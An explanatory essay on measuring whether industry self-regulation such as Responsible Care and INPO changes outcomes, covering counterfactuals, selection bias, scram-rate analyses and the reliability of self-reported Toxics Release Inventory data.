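# Measuring whether industry self-regulation changes outcomes

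## What it means for self-regulation to change an outcome

In industry self-regulation, firms in an industry set rules for their own conduct that go beyond what the law requires, usually through a trade association. The rules may cover reactor safety, toxic waste, forestry or the transport of dangerous goods. Self-regulation differs from law because no government writes the rules, and from a company's private policy because competitors adopt them together. Formal schemes are rare. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* found around 2000 that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had a code of environmental management. The chemical, oil and forestry associations wrote theirs when polls showed that the public distrusted them.

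An accident at one plant can damage the reputation of every firm in the industry, so firms share an interest in improving the conduct of the worst among them. But each firm also has an interest in taking credit for a code while avoiding the cost of following it. King and Lenox describe two predictions in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Some scholars think members will shame laggards, share methods that work and gradually change what managers regard as normal. Others think that if an association cannot punish anyone, dirty firms will join to look responsible and then do little. Either could be true of a given programme, and researchers have been trying to find out which since the 1990s.

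Much of that work concerns one programme, Responsible Care. It began in Canada in 1984. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, created the US version in October 1989, five years after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every firm in the association must adopt it. National associations now run the programme in nearly 70 economies, according to *Responsible Care*, a page by ICCA, the international federation of chemical associations.

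The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, regulates the American nuclear industry. The industry also has its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which assesses how well its members run their plants. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the industry set up INPO in 1979, after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, put INPO's staff at 300, with about 60 more people on loan from the industry.

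For chemical plants, researchers have mostly used the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public database of toxic releases that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps. Plants that handle more than a set quantity of a listed chemical must report to it every year, using figures they prepare themselves. The reports go back to 1987.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

A programme can be active for years without reducing any harm, and most of what associations publish describes activity. It helps to distinguish inputs, outputs and outcomes. Inputs are what members put in place, such as the codes they adopt and the managers they appoint. Outputs are the work that can be counted afterwards, such as audits done, staff trained and forms filed. Outcomes are the harm or performance that the programme is meant to change, such as accidents or pounds of a toxic chemical released.

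Responsible Care's inputs are ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contain more than 100 management practices. The pollution prevention code requires members to achieve "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but sets no amount, and King and Lenox note that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. The program has fewer outputs. Each member grades its own progress every year, and its chief executive signs the result. From 1994 a member could also invite a team of industry managers and outsiders to verify its systems, and about half had done so by July 2000. According to Nash, such a team would check that a company had a documented plan for responding to a chemical transport accident but would not evaluate whether the plan was any good. So a member could do well on every measure of inputs and outputs while its plants released as much as before.

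Evaluators often stop at these early stages because they have no other data. Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* cites a review of 88 industry-sponsored initiatives worldwide, which typically made no provision for monitoring or public reporting. Harrison compares sponsors that do publish evaluations to students who write and grade their own exams.

Authors use different terms for the same stage. When King and Lenox write that Responsible Care sets standards "for inputs but not for outputs", they mean emissions by "outputs", which Harrison calls outcomes. Harrison also separates outcomes from impacts on health or the environment, and gives a case where the distinction matters. Canadian plants reported a 30 percent fall in the weight of their on-site toxic releases between 1993 and 1998, but when Harrison and a colleague weighted each chemical by its toxicity,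 they found a 9 percent rise. An evaluator who measured only pounds would have recorded an improvement, though people living nearby may not have benefited.

### The effect on members

Suppose the evaluator has settled on an outcome, say a firm's toxic emissions in a given year, and calls it Y. For each firm there are two possible values of Y in that year. Y(1) is what the firm emits if it belongs to the programme, and Y(0) is what the same firm emits in the same year if it does not. The difference Y(1) − Y(0) is what membership does to that firm. Averaged over the firms that actually joined, it becomes

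E[Y(1) − Y(0) | member]

where E stands for an average and the bar restricts the average to members. This is the effect on members. When the outcome is emissions, a negative number is good news. The World Bank's *Impact evaluation in practice*, a textbook on measuring the results of public programmes, uses the name "treatment-on-the-treated" for the same quantity.

The average effect on members may not apply to other firms, because members may be a small and unusual group. In King and Lenox's data, about 130 of roughly 1,500 chemical firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and they were larger than the rest. A programme could change those 130 firms a lot and have no effect on a small firm later pushed into joining. A government that wanted to make membership compulsory would need to know the average effect over all firms instead.

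Once a firm has joined, its records can show Y(1) but not Y(0), because Y(0) is the outcome the firm would have had over the same period without the programme. This missing value is called the counterfactual. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the impossibility of observing both values for the same unit the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. More data do not solve this problem, since even a complete record of members' releases would not include Y(0) for the years of membership.

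Holland illustrates the problem with a light switch. Someone who flicks it and sees the lamp come on has seen the room with the switch off and with it on, but at different moments. To conclude that the switch lit the lamp, they have to assume that it would otherwise have stayed dark, and that assumption would be much weaker if the lamp had been flickering by itself all evening. The other approach, which Holland calls the statistical solution, compares different units and uses the average outcome of the untreated ones in place of the missing average. Both approaches replace Y(0) with something observable and rest on an assumption that the data usually cannot test.

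### Two comparisons that mislead

The figures below illustrate the two routes using an invented industry in which some firms join a programme and others do not. Each figure is the average emissions per firm.

| | Before the programme | After the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 70 |
| Non-members | 60 | 48 |

An evaluator who looks only at the members sees emissions fall from 100 to 70 and credits the programme with a reduction of 30. This before-and-after comparison uses 100 as the counterfactual, which assumes that members would have kept emitting that much if they had never joined. There is reason to doubt this, because the non-members in the table cut their emissions by a fifth without any programme. Perhaps a new law applied to everybody, solvents became expensive, or demand fell.

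Another evaluator compares emissions in the later year only. Members emit 70 and non-members 48, so the programme seems to have raised members' emissions by 22. This comparison uses the non-members' 48 as the counterfactual, which assumes that members would have emitted the same amount if they had stayed out. But members were already emitting 40 more than non-members before the programme existed.

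The same four figures have produced a success and a failure. To see where each answer goes wrong, suppose that the true counterfactual for members was 80. Then the effect on members is 70 − 80 = −10, a real but modest reduction. The before-and-after comparison gives −30, which is the true −10 plus a fall of 20 that would have happened anyway. The comparison of levels gives +22, which is the true −10 plus a gap of 32 that would have separated the groups anyway. In general, when the programme leaves non-members untouched, the comparison of levels works out as

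E[Y | member] − E[Y | non-member] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | member] + (E[Y(0) | member] − E[Y(0) | non-member])

The term in round brackets is the bias from self-selection. Firms choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members before the programme has any effect. The bias can have either sign. The programme looks better than it is if firms join because they were about to clean up anyway, and worse if they join because they pollute heavily and want cover from criticism.

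The counterfactual of 80 was an assumption that the table does not prove. If it had been 65, the programme would have raised members' emissions by 5. Subtracting the non-members' fall of 12 from the members' fall of 30 gives a reduction of 18, but this assumes that members' emissions would also have fallen by 12 without the programme. Any estimate of the effect on members relies on a guess at the counterfactual and is only as good as that guess.

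Mistakes of this kind can decide policy. The World Bank textbook describes an imaginary health insurance subsidy that the government will expand nationwide only if it cuts yearly health spending by at least $9 a person. Comparing enrolled households before and after gives a cut of $6.60, so the scheme should stop. Comparing enrolled with non-enrolled households gives a cut of $13.90, or $9.40 after adjusting for their other recorded characteristics, and either figure is large enough to expand the scheme.

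In 1994 the Canadian government and some industry representatives challenged firms to reduce their discharges of toxic substances, and let each plant measure its reductions from any year after 1987. By the end of 1998 participants had reported a 67 percent reduction, but Harrison notes that, on the programme's own figures, roughly half of it came before the launch. Using the reported reduction as the programme's effect assumes that discharges would otherwise have stayed at their level from years before the launch, which strongly favours the sponsor.

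### What the counterfactual has to include

"Without the programme" can mean that one firm stays out while the programme carries on around it, or that the programme never existed. The two differ when a programme affects firms that did not join, which economists call spillover. Responsible Care members have to check how their distributors handle chemicals, and the distributors' own association responded in 1991 with a code modelled on Responsible Care. If those distributors became safer, Responsible Care deserves part of the credit, yet a comparison of members with non-members would make it look less effective, because the non-members' safety record would have improved. Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020), in *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects*, warn that standard evaluation techniques do not estimate a programme's impact accurately when there is spillover.

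Self-regulation may also delay or prevent a law. Harrison cites a European Commission survey in which about two thirds of industry respondents named avoiding or postponing regulation as the most important benefit of voluntary environmental agreements. If a programme does delay or prevent a law, then without the programme that law would have been in force, and emissions might have been lower. The programme could then reduce members' emissions from their earlier levels and still leave the public worse off than the law would have. Comparing members with non-members cannot detect this, because neither group is subject to the law. Studies of the effect on members therefore answer a narrower question than whether an industry should regulate itself, though a programme that does not improve its members' performance is hard to defend on environmental grounds.

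### Four difficulties

Anyone who wants to improve on the two naive comparisons meets four practical difficulties.

The outcome data often come from the firms under study. Plants prepare their own TRI reports and, as Harrison notes, may estimate their releases instead of measuring them. Firms also choose whether to join, and King and Lenox found that in 1990 the participants in Responsible Care tended to pollute more than other firms of their size and line of business. Effects may arrive late. Responsible Care's members had until 31 December 1999 to put every practice in place, three years after King and Lenox's emissions data end. Sometimes there are no nonmembers to compare with. According to the NRC, every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously since INPO began.

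## Industry records and the missing comparison group, 1979 to the 1990s

The first claims that self-regulation worked relied on the industries' own figures. Chemical associations reported how many of their members had implemented the codes, and nuclear operators could point to a decline in emergency shutdowns. The chemical associations did not compare their members with non-members, and the nuclear industry had no non-members.

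### What the chemical associations counted

In *Policing Pollution*, Neil Gunningham (1994), a law professor at the Australian National University, made an early attempt to judge the value of Responsible Care members' yearly self-assessments. He studied the programme mainly in Australia, where it began in 1989, and to a lesser extent in North America. The Australian association sent its members self-evaluation forms and followed up with firms that did not return them, but it did not check whether the answers were accurate.

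The Australian association reported about 40 percent compliance with its first four codes within one to two years, and predicted full compliance within three. The Canadian association's president said that members had about 90 percent of the code elements in place by the end of 1992 and 96 percent a year later. These figures measure inputs rather than outcomes. The American association claimed that its members' emissions fell by more than 29 percent over the five years to 1993, but this is a before-and-after comparison, and the five years began before the US programme existed.

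Robert Kennedy, chief executive of Union Carbide, conceded in 1992 that the voluntary reports were "a random walk", because companies used different formats, databases, time frames and definitions. Gunningham also quotes a critic who pointed out that emissions can fall simply because a plant is producing less.

Gunningham interviewed government officials, public interest groups and community representatives, who thought much less of the programme than the industry did. They complained that the associations still fought almost every proposed regulation, and that firms withheld information they were supposed to share under their own code on the community's "right to know". He suspected that a majority of the industry's employees, including middle managers, had never heard of Responsible Care or barely knew what it involved. He admitted that his interviewees could rarely offer more than anecdotes.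 His study is a good reason to distrust the self-assessments, but it doesn't measure the programme's effect on emissions. He called the results so far mixed and thought that a full evaluation was some years away.

A later Canadian case study had better data but a similar problem. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004) report that members of the Canadian association cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999. Output grew over the same period, so lower production does not explain the cut. But the government had also begun requiring plants to report their releases, was running its own voluntary reduction programme, and had set legal targets for some chemicals, including chlorofluorocarbons, which members cut by 94 percent. Moffet and his co-authors accept that Responsible Care cannot take all the credit, and its share cannot be worked out from the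 trend alone.

### The nuclear record after Three Mile Island

INPO's supporters had a more impressive record. By 1985 the institute had more than 400 employees and an annual budget of $44 million. It inspected its members' plants, accredited their training programmes, circulated reports of problems elsewhere and helped with equipment that kept failing. Between 1979 and 1989 the industry's training staff grew eightfold. American utilities had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988.

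In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees argued that nuclear safety had changed fundamentally since the Three Mile Island accident and that INPO deserved much of the credit. The title refers to the industry's motive for regulating itself. In her doctoral thesis, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), the economist Catherine Hausman cites Rees for the point that operators realised after the accident that an incident at any one plant could lead to the closure of all of them.

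Severe accidents are too rare to show whether outcomes improved, so people who wanted to show an improvement counted scrams. A scram is a rapid shutdown in which control rods drop into the reactor core and stop the fission. Scrams at high power put violent stress on equipment, and each one tests safety systems that might fail. INPO and the NRC both routinely calculated scram rates and made reducing them an explicit goal.

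David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident*, examined this record more carefully than the industry had. They studied the 47 American plants of more than 200 megawatts that were in commercial operation before 1976. Following these plants until 1991 gave them 5,349 operating spells, each running from a restart to the next outage. The table shows their adjusted estimate beside simple rates derived approximately from their published counts.

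| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams per plant per year | 5.4 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Unplanned outages per plant per year | 7.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Adjusted risk of an unplanned outage (1976–79 = 1) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

The simple rates flatter the industry. Plants spent more time out of service after 1979, and a reactor that is switched off cannot have an unplanned outage. The risk also varies within a plant's cycle, since it is higher just after a restart and after a long repair. David and colleagues dealt with this by estimating a hazard, meaning the risk that a running plant will have an unplanned outage at a given moment. For plant k in period j, after t days of running, they write it as

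h(t) = λ(t) · exp(α_kj + xβ)

λ(t) is a baseline that rises and falls with the length of the spell and is the same for every plant. The x are other features of the spell, such as the time since refuelling and the length of the previous outage, and β are their weights. α_kj is the risk specific to one plant in one period. The last row of the table compares the averages of α across plants.

After this adjustment, the risk fell by about half, while the simple outage rate fell by nearly two thirds. The simple rate fell by similar amounts from each period to the next, but most of the fall in adjusted risk came after 1985. The 95 percent confidence interval for the last period is narrow, from 0.46 to 0.56, so the improvement was real, at least on this measure.

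A plant can have a low outage risk and still have a serious safety flaw. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the site's undamaged reactor had the lowest outage risk of all 47 plants, at a quarter of the average, but it had the same valve flaw that played a major part in the accident at the other reactor.

### What an interrupted time series has to assume

Researchers call the method for crediting INPO with such a fall an interrupted time series. It is a more careful version of the before-and-after comparison. The evaluator measures the outcome many times before the programme starts at time T and many times afterwards, then fits

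Y_t = a + b·t + c·D_t + d·(t − T)·D_t + e_t

where D_t is 0 before the programme and 1 after it, and e_t is random variation. The first two terms, a and b·t, describe the trend that already existed. Extended past T, that line is the counterfactual. The coefficient c measures any sudden jump away from it, and d any change in its slope. If scrams were already falling by a tenth of a scram a year, the programme gets credit only for what exceeds that.

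The method still assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else affecting the outcome changed around the same time. It also needs enough earlier measurements to establish a trend. David and colleagues have four years of data from before INPO and estimate a single level of risk for each plant over those years, so their estimates cannot show whether the risk was already falling.

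The second assumption fails badly for INPO. The accident happened in March 1979, and by the end of 1980 every US utility operating or building a nuclear plant had joined. That same year the NRC introduced an action plan calling for redesigned control rooms and more operator training. It also inspected plants more often and demanded more detailed reports. In 1984 it made operators report every event that set off a safety system, and in the late 1980s it kept several plants shut for years because it judged them unsafe. Regulation had also been tightening well before the accident. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, puts the turning point at about 1970, when new requirements began to multiply and licences began to take longer.

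The kinds of improvement don't help separate INPO's effect from the NRC's, because both concentrated on training, maintenance and scrams. The eightfold growth in training staff, for example, reflects pressure from both. Operators also had a financial motive. At the 27 plants with a significant fall in risk, fewer unplanned outages saved utilities about $48 million a year in replacement power.

David and colleagues also argue against experience as an explanation for the improvement. Plants usually improve quickly at first and then level off, but these plants improved faster after 1985, when they were entering their second decade or were well into it. They think this fits reforms that took years to carry out. I find no reason in their data to disagree about experience, but the timing fits the NRC's reforms just as well as INPO's, and they say they cannot determine how much of the change the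 reforms caused.

### Looking for differences between plants

Even when a whole industry joins at once, differences between plants may still allow a useful comparison. David and colleagues found that the plants with the worst records improved most. Of the 15 plants with the highest risk before the accident, 12 had a statistically significant fall in risk by the last period, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. They take this as a sign that the reforms mattered, since INPO and the NRC would both have concentrated on the worst plants.

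A sceptic could attribute this pattern to chance, since extreme values tend to drift back towards the average. David and colleagues reject that explanation because the safest plants should then have drifted towards the average too, and their records stayed very stable. This is a fair answer, but it only makes chance less likely and does not separate the effect of an INPO inspector's visit from that of the threat of an NRC shutdown.

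They also found that in ten of 11 groups of reactors on the same site, under the same utility, neither the level of risk nor its change over time differed significantly among the reactors. Reactors of similar design and age under different utilities varied far more. Management, which INPO tries to improve, therefore seems to matter a good deal. A researcher who knew how hard INPO pressed each plant, and when, could test whether plants that INPO marked down improved faster than plants with similar scram records that it did not mark down. INPO keeps its plant ratings confidential, so outsiders cannot run this test.

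Reactor ownership did vary, and outsiders could observe it. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing the change in safety at the transferred reactors with the change over the same years at the other reactors.

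The version in her thesis covers 103 reactors. She assumes that the timing of the sales was unrelated to safety. As a check, she compared the two groups' safety records from 1996 to 1998, before any sale, and found no significant difference. Her measures come from the NRC and include fires, serious enforcement actions and "initiating events", which are unplanned shutdowns or changes in power. She chose them partly because operators would find them hard to hide. For instance, the grid meters a reactor's output, so a sudden loss of power would show up in the readings.

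After a sale, initiating events fell by an estimated 17 percent, fires by 46 percent and enforcement actions by 35 percent, relative to the reactors that utilities kept. These estimates are imprecise because the average reactor had slightly less than one initiating event a year. For initiating events, the data are also compatible with a rise of about 6 percent. The sold reactors ran more of the time, so there were more opportunities for something to go wrong. Once Hausman adjusted for this, the estimated fall in initiating events was 28 percent and statistically significant.

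Lei and Tsai (2019) disputed this result in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. After correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods in this line of research, they found much smaller effects on initiating events, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded in *Comment*. Neither side's results give much support to the fear that sales would make reactors less safe, but the size of any improvement is doubtful.

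Every reactor in Hausman's comparison belonged to INPO, before and after the sale. To isolate the effect of a sale, her method removes whatever changed at all reactors in the same year. If INPO made every plant safer in 1999, the method removes that too. Her study can therefore show that owners' incentives may affect safety, but it leaves INPO's contribution unknown. In a 2014 summary of the research, she adds that the safety improvement after sales probably depended on a regulator strong enough to shut unsafe plants. The same may be true of INPO, in which case its effect would not be fixed but would depend on the NRC's backing.

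### What case studies can add

Defenders of case studies reasonably object that statistical studies usually record membership as a 1 or a 0. A company whose chief executive spends a week a year on the programme gets the same 1 as a company that files the form and does nothing more. Someone who interviews managers and reads the minutes can see the difference, and can also see what the programme consists of.

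In 1994 Gunningham found no documented case of a North American association expelling a member over Responsible Care. For their Canadian study, Moffet and his co-authors later learned from an official of the Canadian association that it had asked one company to leave for neglecting the programme's public outreach requirements. They also describe regional groups in which senior managers shared information and put pressure on laggards. Government officials and environmental advocates agreed with the industry that Responsible Care had helped to spread the emissions cuts across all members, and that a few leaders might otherwise have made most of them. The advocates had no obvious reason to flatter the industry, so their agreement is some evidence that the programme had this effect.

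Accounts like these also suggest what to look for in the numbers. If peer pressure works, the worst performers should improve most, and David and colleagues found this pattern among reactors. But pressure from the NRC would produce the same pattern, and their data cannot separate the two. Researchers could use a case study to find out why a particular plant retrained its operators in 1986, and whether its managers were responding to an INPO report or an NRC order.

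Even a good answer would explain only one decision at one plant. It would not show how many other plants would have retrained their operators anyway, and the managers who remember the decision have worked only in an industry where everyone belonged to INPO.

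## The Toxics Release Inventory and the accuracy of self-reported data

Unlike the nuclear industry, the chemical industry allows a comparison between plants inside and outside a self-regulation programme. Most American chemical firms stayed out of Responsible Care, and both groups of plants report their releases to the same database, the TRI. But plants supply all the figures themselves, and most are estimates. An evaluator can tolerate a good deal of error as long as joining the programme does not change how a plant reports. Whether joining might change reporting depends on how plants arrive at their figures.

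### How a plant arrives at a figure

Congress created the TRI in 1986. A plant must report on a listed chemical if it belongs to a listed industry, employs the equivalent of ten full-time staff, and in a given year either makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of the chemical or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds, such as for cleaning. Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026) count 832 entries on the chemical list in *Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers as a Cornerstone of Global Chemicals Management*. Some chemicals have far lower thresholds, such as 10 pounds for mercury. The thresholds apply to the amount a plant handles, so a plant that processes 30,000 pounds of a solvent must report even if it releases none, while a plant that cleans metal with 9,000 pounds doesn't have to report even if all of it evaporates.

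Reports are due by 1 July of the following year. Each plant reports how much of each chemical went into the air, water and land, and how much it sent elsewhere. The law does not require plants to measure these amounts. According to the EPA's *TRI Data Quality Process*, plants often use measurements they already take, usually to comply with another regulation. A plant without suitable measurements must make "reasonable estimates".

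Many plants estimate their releases by multiplying their activity by an emission factor, which is the average release per unit of some process. If the factor is half a pound per ton of product and the plant made 40,000 tons, it reports 20,000 pounds. A consultant told ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, that TRI data are often "80% math and 20% art". Most of the factors are decades old, and ProPublica cites a 2006 finding by the EPA's inspector general that they had significantly underestimated the pollution from several industries.

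Emission factors cause a problem for evaluators. If a programme persuades a plant to fix its leaking valves but the plant keeps using the same factor, its reported releases will not fall, because the factor describes an average plant. A plant that switches to a lower factor will immediately report lower releases, even if it leaves its valves alone.

Another method is mass balance, in which a plant subtracts the amount of a chemical that left in its products and waste from the amount that came in, and counts the difference as released. This works for a factory that buys solvent to clean metal and loses nearly all of it to the air. It fails when the release is tiny compared with the amount passing through the plant. The National Academies' *Accuracy of Toxic Chemical Release Estimates* describes a plant that made 5 million pounds of ethylene a day. Its inputs and outputs agreed to within 1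 percent, which left 50,000 pounds a day unaccounted for, but its actual emissions were about 191 pounds a day. In another case, involving methyl compounds at two factories, the subtraction gave emissions of minus 189,000 pounds.

The National Academies committee concluded that direct measurement is best but not always feasible. It also thought that data on the quantities a plant buys and ships would help expose gross overestimates.

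Each summer, EPA staff check the reports by contacting plants with the largest changes from the year before, the largest releases to air or water, or the highest risk scores. A later round may pick out plants that reported identical quantities two years running, or almost no air releases of a volatile chemical that they hold in bulk. These checks are good at finding mistakes that produce unusual figures, but they would probably miss a plant that leaves out the same fifth of its emissions every year.

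Plants can also revise old reports at any time, so researchers who download the same year's data on different dates can get different numbers. ProPublica reports that several plants edited their past reports after the EPA decided that ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer, was 30 times more dangerous than it had thought. Much of the recorded pollution disappeared as a result. The new figures may well have been more accurate, but the plants had a reason to recheck numbers that had become embarrassing and no similar reason to recheck the others.

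### Purchases reported as releases

A Boeing plant in Portland, Oregon, reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015. It reported 1,954 pounds for 2016 and 5,556 for 2017, and the reported amount stayed at that level for two more years. One form of chromium, hexavalent chromium, is a potent carcinogen. TRI forms do not separate it from the other forms, so the EPA assumed that about a fifth of the total was hexavalent. When ProPublica's reporters combined the EPA's figures into a national map of cancer risk, Portland appeared as one of the worst places in the country because of this one plant.

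The reporter sent to investigate interviewed 39 people, including workers at the plant, and none had heard of a spike. Boeing had told Oregon regulators that it released 0.53 pounds of hexavalent chromium in 2016. Oregon requires companies to show their calculations and checks them, and its records supported the low figure. In 2016 Boeing had started counting all the chromate materials it bought in its reports to the EPA, even though most of them ended up on aircraft or in pollution filters. When EPA staff asked the plant about its figures, it said they were accurate. Boeing agreed to amend its reports after ProPublica contacted it.

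ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 plants that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk to their neighbours. Of the 109 that replied, 29 percent found errors in their reports. Many of the mistakes were trivial, such as a number in the wrong place, the wrong method of calculation or, again, purchases entered as releases.

The 29 percent figure can't be applied to all TRI reports, because ProPublica picked plants whose reported figures implied a high risk. A plant that has overstated its releases a hundredfold is much more likely to make such a list than a plant that has understated them. The reporters also acknowledge that it is far easier to get corrections from companies that overreported, and that some companies may have revised their figures down to avoid bad publicity. Still, the replies show that large companies make gross errors that last for years. The threat of a penalty may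 do little to prevent these errors, since EPA fines are almost always for failing to report rather than for reporting the wrong number.

### Thresholds and a changing list

A plant whose chemical use falls below the reporting threshold can stop reporting while it is still polluting. The National Academies committee described a hypothetical lock maker that buys 30,000 pounds of a degreasing solvent a year, of which 28,000 pounds evaporate. If it cut its use to 9,900 pounds, about 9,200 pounds would still evaporate, a two-thirds reduction in releases. But the plant would be under the 10,000-pound threshold and could stop reporting, and anyone who read the missing report as a zero would record a 100 percent reduction.

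Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that up to 40 percent of the decline in reported toxic releases in Massachusetts could be due to plants not reporting because of reporting thresholds. She also found that ignoring the thresholds when ranking plants by their releases could put a plant in the wrong quarter of the ranking up to 45 percent of the time.

Reporting thresholds affect a comparison of Responsible Care members with non-members because the members were larger. Smaller plants are more likely to be near a threshold, so non-members' reported releases should fall faster than their actual releases as some plants drop out of the data. Members would then seem to have made less progress relative to non-members than they did.

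The reporting rules have also changed repeatedly. According to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, the EPA more than doubled the number of chemicals covered in the 1990s and added 30 percent more industries. In January 2001 the EPA cut the reporting threshold for lead from 25,000 pounds to 100. A December 2006 rule let more plants file a short form instead of the detailed one. The GAO warned in *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007) that this could reduce the information available to many communities, and Congress reversed the rule in 2009.

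Most of the recent additions are PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals that hardly break down in the environment. The list included 205 PFAS after a January 2025 rule, according to the EPA's *TRI Laws and Regulatory Activities*, and a February 2026 EPA rule added one more. That chemical has a reporting threshold of 100 pounds. The first reports on it are due in July 2027, according to National Law Review's *EPA Adds PFHxS-Na to Toxics Release Inventory*. The EPA has also proposed adding 16 more PFAS and 15 PFAS categories.

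Total reported pounds jump whenever the list grows. The usual remedy is to count only the chemicals and industries that were on the list throughout, as *Grow and Pollute but Invest and Clean* (2026) does for 1992 to 2023. This removes the false jumps, but a plant that replaces a listed solvent with an unlisted one will still seem to have cleaned up, however harmful the new solvent is to people.

The same study counts a missing report as zero, with the caveat that the plant may still have released something. According to the study, the omitted releases should have a limited effect on the totals. That may be true for the country as a whole, but Bennear's estimate is a reason to test this assumption before relying on it to measure a trend.

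### Adjusting for output and toxicity

Researchers can separate real cuts from falls in output by using the production ratio, which plants also report. The ratio is this year's output from the process that uses the chemical, divided by last year's. If a plant's releases fall from 1,000 pounds to 900 and its ratio is 0.9, its releases fell only as much as its output. If the ratio is 1.2, the expected release was 1,200 pounds, so the plant released a quarter less than expected.

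Plants calculate the ratio themselves, and one might count tons of product while another counts hours of operation. Small errors also compound when a researcher multiplies the ratios over several years. If a plant's output and releases never change but it reports a ratio of 1.05 each year, after five years its output will seem to have grown by 28 percent and its releases per unit of output will seem to have fallen by 22 percent.

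Adjusting for toxicity is more important, because a pound of one chemical can do thousands of times more harm than a pound of another. Toxicity-weighted emissions are

W = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + …

where E₁ is the number of pounds released of the first chemical, w₁ is its toxicity weight, and so on through the list. The EPA publishes weights as part of its Risk-Screening Environmental Indicators model. They depend on how people are exposed as well as on the chemical, as *Industrial point source emissions and incident breast and lung cancers* explains, because breathing in a metal and swallowing it can carry different risks.

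The figures below are invented. The solvent has a weight of 1 and the carcinogen a weight of 1,000.

| | Solvent (lb) | Carcinogen (lb) | Total pounds | Toxicity-weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Plant B | 5,000 | 200 | 5,200 | 205,000 |
| Plant B, a year later | 1,000 | 250 | 1,250 | 251,000 |

In a hypothetical example, plant A releases 19 times as many pounds as plant B, but plant B's releases are twice as harmful. A year later, plant B has cut its pounds by 76 percent, yet its toxicity-weighted total has risen by 22 percent. Harrison found the same reversal in Canadian data.

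Weighting also has drawbacks. The weights change as toxicologists learn more, so a researcher has to apply one set to every year. Otherwise a plant with steady emissions of ethylene oxide would have seemed to get 30 times worse when the EPA raised its estimate of the chemical's risk. Weighting also magnifies mistakes in the most toxic chemicals. Boeing's mistaken report of an extra 5,000 pounds of chromium made a map of cancer risk show a severe hazard that didn't exist. The error would hardly have affected a ranking by pounds, since the largest releases in the TRI run to hundreds of millions of pounds.

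### Checking the reports against measurements

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with readings from the EPA's nearby pollution monitors. They found that when plants reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always record similar drops in concentration. Reported drops in emissions may therefore not be real. But traffic, weather and other factories also affect the readings, so a mismatch at one site does not prove that a particular plant misreported.

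Monitors at a plant's boundary give a cleaner comparison. Since 2018 the EPA has required oil refineries to measure benzene at their fences. Oil & Gas Watch, a news site, reports on a study of three refineries by an environmental advocacy group and two air-pollution modellers. They used standard software to predict the benzene level at each refinery's fence from its reported 2019 emissions, then compared this with the measured level after subtracting benzene from other sources. The measured levels were 7, 28 and 27 times the predicted ones. At one refinery a leaking tank released over eight tons of benzene in about two months, more than three times what the refinery reported for the whole year.

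The group campaigns against refinery pollution, the three refineries were not a random sample, and the emissions figures came from an EPA inventory other than the TRI. But refineries estimate their emissions in similar ways for both inventories, and even a threefold error in the model would not explain a 28-fold gap.

Later work has used the fence monitors by themselves. The Environmental Defense Fund, another advocacy group, reports that between 2018 and 2023 benzene levels at refinery fences in Texas and Louisiana were more than five times those in California and Washington, and that refinery size did not explain the difference well. The analysis compared places and did not test the companies' reports, but it suggests what evaluators could do if similar measurements existed for chemical plants and went back to the 1980s.

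Such data will probably arrive slowly. A 2024 rule required more companies to begin monitoring in June 2026. According to the Environmental Integrity Project, the group behind the three-refinery study, the Trump administration invited companies in March 2025 to request a two-year exemption and has granted many of the requests.

### Benford's law

Where no monitors exist, researchers have looked for signs of error in the numbers themselves. In many large collections of figures, the first digit is 1 far more often than 9. Benford's law gives the expected share of figures that begin with the digit d:

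P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, the first digit is 1 in 30.1 percent of figures, 2 in 17.6 percent, 3 in 12.5 percent, and 9 in 4.6 percent. The law tends to hold when figures spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude. A quantity has to double to get from 100 to 200 but has to grow by only 11 percent to get from 900 to 1,000, so fewer figures start with 9. People who make up numbers usually don't reproduce this pattern.

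De Marchi and Hamilton first checked that the concentrations recorded by the EPA's monitors followed Benford's law, which predicts that lower first digits appear more often than higher ones. They then looked for the same pattern in the TRI. The plants' reports for lead and nitric acid did not follow it. They concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two chemicals, both of which the EPA regulates heavily.

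Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used the same idea to study the 2001 lead rule. They found that lead reports became significantly more accurate after the rule took effect. This surprised them, because the chance of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting had apparently both fallen. They attribute the improvement to the rule making companies invest in better record-keeping, and to greater public awareness of the dangers of lead.

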